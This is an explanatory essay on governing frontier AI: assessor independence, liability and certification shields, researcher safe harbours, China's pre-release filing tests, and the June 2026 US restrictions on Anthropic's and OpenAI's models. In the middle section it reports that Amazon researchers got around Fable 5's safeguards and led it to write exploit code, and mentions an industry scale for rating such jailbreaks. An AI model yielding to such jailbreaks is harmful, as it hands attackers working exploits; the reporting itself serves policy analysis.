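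Rotating assessors brings in someone with no past approvals to defend. The EU generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years. The US audit oversight board considered a similar rule but dropped it after opposition from business. In AI, a new assessor would need months to learn a developer's systems. A developer that still chose the replacement could also use rotation to get rid of a strict assessor.

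Assessors also care about their next job. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has an independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises it for overlooking assessors' recent jobs at AI companies and pending offers from them. He also objects that the standard lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so replacing client fees with donations may just shift the conflict of interest to donors.

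He adds that a developer can use future access as a reward. METR reviewed Mythos 5.1 without pay, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold, but it could have chosen not to invite METR back. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues when findings are unflattering. Companies can ignore an open letter, so a legal right of access would protect assessors more, particularly if a public body decided who could use it.

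### Suing the assessor

Lawmakers could let victims sue an assessor for a negligent report. The assessor would then have money at stake, as an insurer does, but only for mistakes that a competent assessor would have avoided.

Courts have long worried about how far such liability would extend. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that an auditor had carelessly approved, and lost its money when the borrower failed. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue for negligence because it had no contract with the auditor. The court reasoned that otherwise one oversight could expose an auditor to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. Some American states have since allowed more such claims. An AI catastrophe would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, and the damages could far exceed the assessor's assets.

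A compromise would make assessors liable for negligence up to a fixed sum and require them to insure against that liability. The FRONTIER Act would instead shield its licensed verifiers from negligence claims.

### When a certificate protects the company

Some proposals offer the developer legal protection for passing an assessment. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan Fathom promoted in 2025, in which companies would volunteer for certification by an independent verification organisation and, if certified, receive protection from some legal risk. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman argued that certified companies would be safer than the industry norm. The offer gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and some certainty about what the law expects of them.

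Critics object that the same offer removes a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over the life of a model, and a $10 million filter would reduce this to $20 million, so the filter is worth buying. If a certificate protects the developer from all these claims and the certifier doesn't require the filter, the developer would spend $10 million on it and save nothing. Weil makes this argument, and Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms* argued that an early version of California's SB 813 would remove companies' main incentive for safety. The certifier would have to think of every worthwhile precaution, because the developer would no longer have a financial reason to look for more.

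Full immunity blocks a victim's claim, whereas a presumption of reasonable care, like the one in an earlier version of SB 813, leaves the victim a chance of winning, though a poor one when the company holds the evidence. A 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully shielding them, according to Weil. A court might reasonably give some weight to a thorough audit, as long as the victim can see the report and challenge it.

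### Researchers whom the developer has not hired

Academics, journalists and independent security researchers can examine AI products without a contract, so they have no client to please. They also look for harms that an auditor's instructions omit. But a developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and they may fear legal action. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that software security has legal protections, reporting systems and rewards for people who find flaws, while general-purpose AI largely lacks them.

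A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. The rules would have to separate genuine research from attempts to misuse a model, and developers who wrote the rules could use them to exclude critics. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators vet researchers and can then require the largest platforms to give those researchers data for studying systemic risks. A similar rule for AI could give researchers records that ordinary users never see, although few developers or governments would want to share their most sensitive material this widely. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter treats broader access for researchers as a complement to evaluators working inside companies, and neither could easily replace the other.

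### What independence does not fix

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Each proposal could fail in at least one of these ways.

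Insurance is weakest on the first, because an insurer has little reason to investigate a disaster too large for it to pay for. Liability shields are most open to the third. The second is a problem for any scheme that covers only frontier developers and catastrophic risk, since such a scheme would not help a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. Compulsory insurance for hiring tools might not help that applicant much either. Applicants rarely discover that a tool is biased, so they seldom sue, and an insurer that expects few claims will charge little to cover a biased tool.

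The Center's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even a randomly assigned assessor, paid from a common fund and inspected by a strict public board, could give an honest report based on a test that misses the danger.

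## Should AI developers or models need a government's permission?

An outside assessor can usually only report what it finds. Under the Illinois law, and probably under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could still release a model that its assessor considered unsafe. Requiring the government's permission would take the decision to release away from the developer. In China, companies must pass an official check before offering a chatbot to the public. No American law requires permission to release a model, but in June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to hold back a third.

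### Four powers that people call licensing

People use "licensing" for at least four different powers, which require a regulator to know and prove very different things.

| Power | What must the regulator find out? | Who must prove what? | What happens if the evidence is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a developer | Who trains large models, and how to reach them | The developer gives accurate details | The developer carries on |
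| Licensing a developer | Whether the company is competent, secure and honest | The developer proves that it is fit | A newcomer has to wait |
| Approving each model | Whether this model is safe enough to release | The developer proves that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |
| Stopping a model in an emergency | Whether this model is a serious danger now | The government proves the danger | The model stays on the market |

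From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to file details of their owners and contacts, which is a form of registration. A developer licence would work more like a banking licence. The regulator would examine the company and then mostly trust it to make sound decisions about each product. Approving every model would take much more work, because the regulator would have to assess each one before anyone could buy it.

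The last column matters especially for AI because the evidence is often unclear. Suppose tests can't settle whether a new model would help an amateur make a pathogen. Under prior approval, the public can't use the model until the developer produces better evidence, while under an emergency power, the public can use it until the government produces better evidence.

A government can hold several of these powers at once. The American aviation regulator approves each aircraft design, separately certifies the factory that builds it, and can ground the aircraft later, as it did with the 737 MAX.

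### China's assessment and filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a tool that employers use internally to rank job applicants would probably not need a filing.

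The company may do the security assessment itself or hire a third party, so the Chinese system begins with self-assessment too. But it leaves the company less room for judgement than the EU AI Act does, because the technical standard sets pass marks. The version issued in February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, required the company to:

- check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable;
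- put at least 1,000 questions to the model, drawn from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
- put at least 300 questions to the model that it ought to refuse, and see it refuse at least 95%.

The company then sends its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there examine the documents and test the service themselves before passing the case to the national office. If a company builds its product on a model that has already been through this process, it can use a simpler local registration.

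Formally, China requires a filing rather than a licence. The general rules on filing algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after launch, and give officials 30 working days to process complete documents. But companies wait for clearance before they launch public chatbots. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months.

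The Cyberspace Administration announced that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total passed 600 in 2025. The agency publishes the successful filings but not the number of applications, refusals or withdrawals, or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. A company that fails can revise its model and try again, and may never appear in any record as refused.

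The Chinese system shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before release without stopping the industry. It is weaker evidence on whether prior approval prevents catastrophes, because the 31 risks are mainly about content. The list starts with violations of "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination and privacy infringements. A model could pass all three tests above and still be very good at breaking into computers.

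### What happened in the United States in June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

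Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it suspended access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

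The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's account of the dispute, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and it says the government described its evidence only verbally, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

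Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

Meanwhile OpenAI had shown the government its next models, the GPT-5.6 series. On 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and doesn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch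 to around 20 partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

### Was this licensing in practice?

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step created a licence, but the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. He describes a later request to OpenAI as voluntary "in name only".

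Conner's think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but others described the events similarly. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) was published on 29 June, and a page from AEI, a conservative think tank, refers to "an ad hoc licensing regime". The administration's own words support these descriptions. According to GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His letter lifting the controls, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. So for 18 days Anthropic was under an actual licence requirement, though it applied to exporting the models rather than releasing them.

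The order's disclaimer is consistent with this, because it covers only what that section of the order authorises. The Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports, which the disclaimer does not affect.

The best evidence on the other side is that OpenAI called its case voluntary and distinguished it from Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). The company had also been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

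"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of June and early July 2026. The government could stop a release, had just done so, and decided when two leading companies could sell their newest models. It is harder to say whether it still fits, because the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that joins can still share its models with foreign governments.

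### Who could stop a model under the main proposals?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary could act in two stages:

1. A *provisional order* needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
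2. A *final order* needs a written finding with the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A company that broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The Anthropic episode lasted 18 days, so it could have begun and ended under a provisional order without a judge considering the evidence. Anthropic would at least have received written reasons for the order and written conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days.

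The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge any other method in court. That would make the events of June much harder to repeat, though perhaps not impossible, because an official could give a different reason for an export control, such as protecting American technology from foreign spies.

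On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power appears to be narrower than the one Anthropic proposed in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the June framework as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed.

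OpenAI's blueprint, also from June 2026, would not give the government power to stop a release. Developers would have to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block" anything, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, whose critique reproduces the blueprint and examines each provision, points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. In a later statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, which suggests that it accepts some limits on release in principle.

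| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary | A court, at the government's request | Nobody, because the evaluator only gives advice |
| On what proof? | A preliminary determination, then a written finding, of imminent catastrophic risk | Proof to the court of imminent catastrophic risk | None would be enough |
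| When do the courts come in? | After a final order | Before the government can block the model | After harm, if victims sue |

None of the three would require government approval for every model. Both bills put the burden of proof on the government, and it would be hard to prove that a danger nobody has seen before is "imminent". METR's best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, even combined with doubts about the evidence for that guess, would fall far short of proving imminent danger.

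### The case for approval before release

Supporters of prior approval often point to medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit safety evidence before sale, but approval was automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The next year Congress ended automatic approval and required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

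OpenAI's deadline rule would work much like the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected before a deadline. Thalidomide stayed off the American market because one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more data. Congress did not want to rely on one reviewer's persistence again, so in 1962 it required the agency to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

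The analogy also supports an argument about incentives. A company that can't sell its product until it has shown that it is safe enough will pay for better tests. If the government has to show that the product is unsafe, the company may benefit from testing less thoroughly. Applying the same rule to every developer would also keep a company that delayed a model for more testing from losing customers to a rival that didn't.

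Some harms from AI can't be undone, which is probably the best reason to check models before release rather than after. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours, but it can't recall published weights, because anyone may have a copy. A fine or a lawsuit wouldn't reverse a pandemic. An emergency power helps only if officials notice the danger in time to stop it.

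AI differs from medicines in important ways. Drug companies can measure a drug's effects by testing it on volunteers, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a catastrophe caused by AI. People also constantly look for new ways around a model's safeguards, while drugs don't face opponents who are trying to make them dangerous. And approval before release would miss the risks from models that a company uses only internally, unless the law covered them separately.

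### Problems with any licence

The value of a government's approval depends on how accurate its tests are. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about 86% of the blocked models would be safe (98 ÷ 114). Blocking all 114 would still be worthwhile if a dangerous model did more than about six times as much harm as blocking a safe one (98 ÷ 16), and for catastrophic risks the ratio could be far higher. But the regulator would also approve four dangerous models, and its approval might make their users less careful.

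A regulator also needs to decide what counts as failing. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, developers could release nothing, because no company can make a model completely resistant to tricks that get around safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scale for rating these tricks. It would score how much new ability a trick unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. A regulator could use the scale to set a threshold, but the regulator would then depend on a measure that the companies wrote.

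Supporters can reply that approval can come in stages. A regulator could let a few hundred organisations use a model first, watch what happens and then widen access. GPT-5.6 went through a hurried version of this process.

Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI complained that the limited release kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Medicines again offer some evidence. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to different causes. After Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in 1992, its reviews became much faster, so a lack of staff had caused some of the delay. If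 an evaluator of an AI model misses its deadline, Khan suggests a limited extension, while OpenAI would let the release go ahead.

Licences can also protect established companies. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion project and 10% to the cost of a $200 million one. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring licences only for the most expensive models, or by paying for the tests from public funds. They can't remove it, because any threshold raises costs for companies that cross it, and the companies already above it will lobby over where it is set.

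Models with published weights are the hardest problem for any national system. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once the weights are public, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. A check before release would do the most good, but an American licence requirement could stop only American companies from publishing their weights, not foreign ones. If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 denied criminals very little. Licensing would still delay the release of the most dangerous abilities if American models have them first. Defenders could use that time to repair their systems, though how much they would get depends on how far behind the open models are.

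### Problems with secret discretion

Other objections are mainly about how the American government acted in June. Companies couldn't know in advance what would lead to a ban, Anthropic received no written details of the concern, and no court examined the decision. A licensing law could avoid these problems by requiring published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models on those terms.

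Political misuse is the most serious of these objections. Conner imagines an administration secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while its Democratic counterpart has to wait, or holding up a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts when it imposed the export controls. Because it published no reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the dispute influenced the decision.

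American constitutional law provides a partial model for controlling this kind of discretion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and go promptly to court if it wanted to ban a film. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat a model's weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections whether or not they do. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to the film rules, since the government would have to persuade a judge. That would slow the government's response, and delay matters most when a model is already spreading.

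Publishing the rules would not fully prevent political misuse. China publishes its measures, its standard and the pass marks, and it still uses the system to control what chatbots say about politics. A democratic legislature could allow regulators to refuse a licence only because of dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and courts could enforce that limit. It would be much harder to stop officials from applying those grounds more strictly to companies they disliked, especially while the tests leave so much to their judgement.
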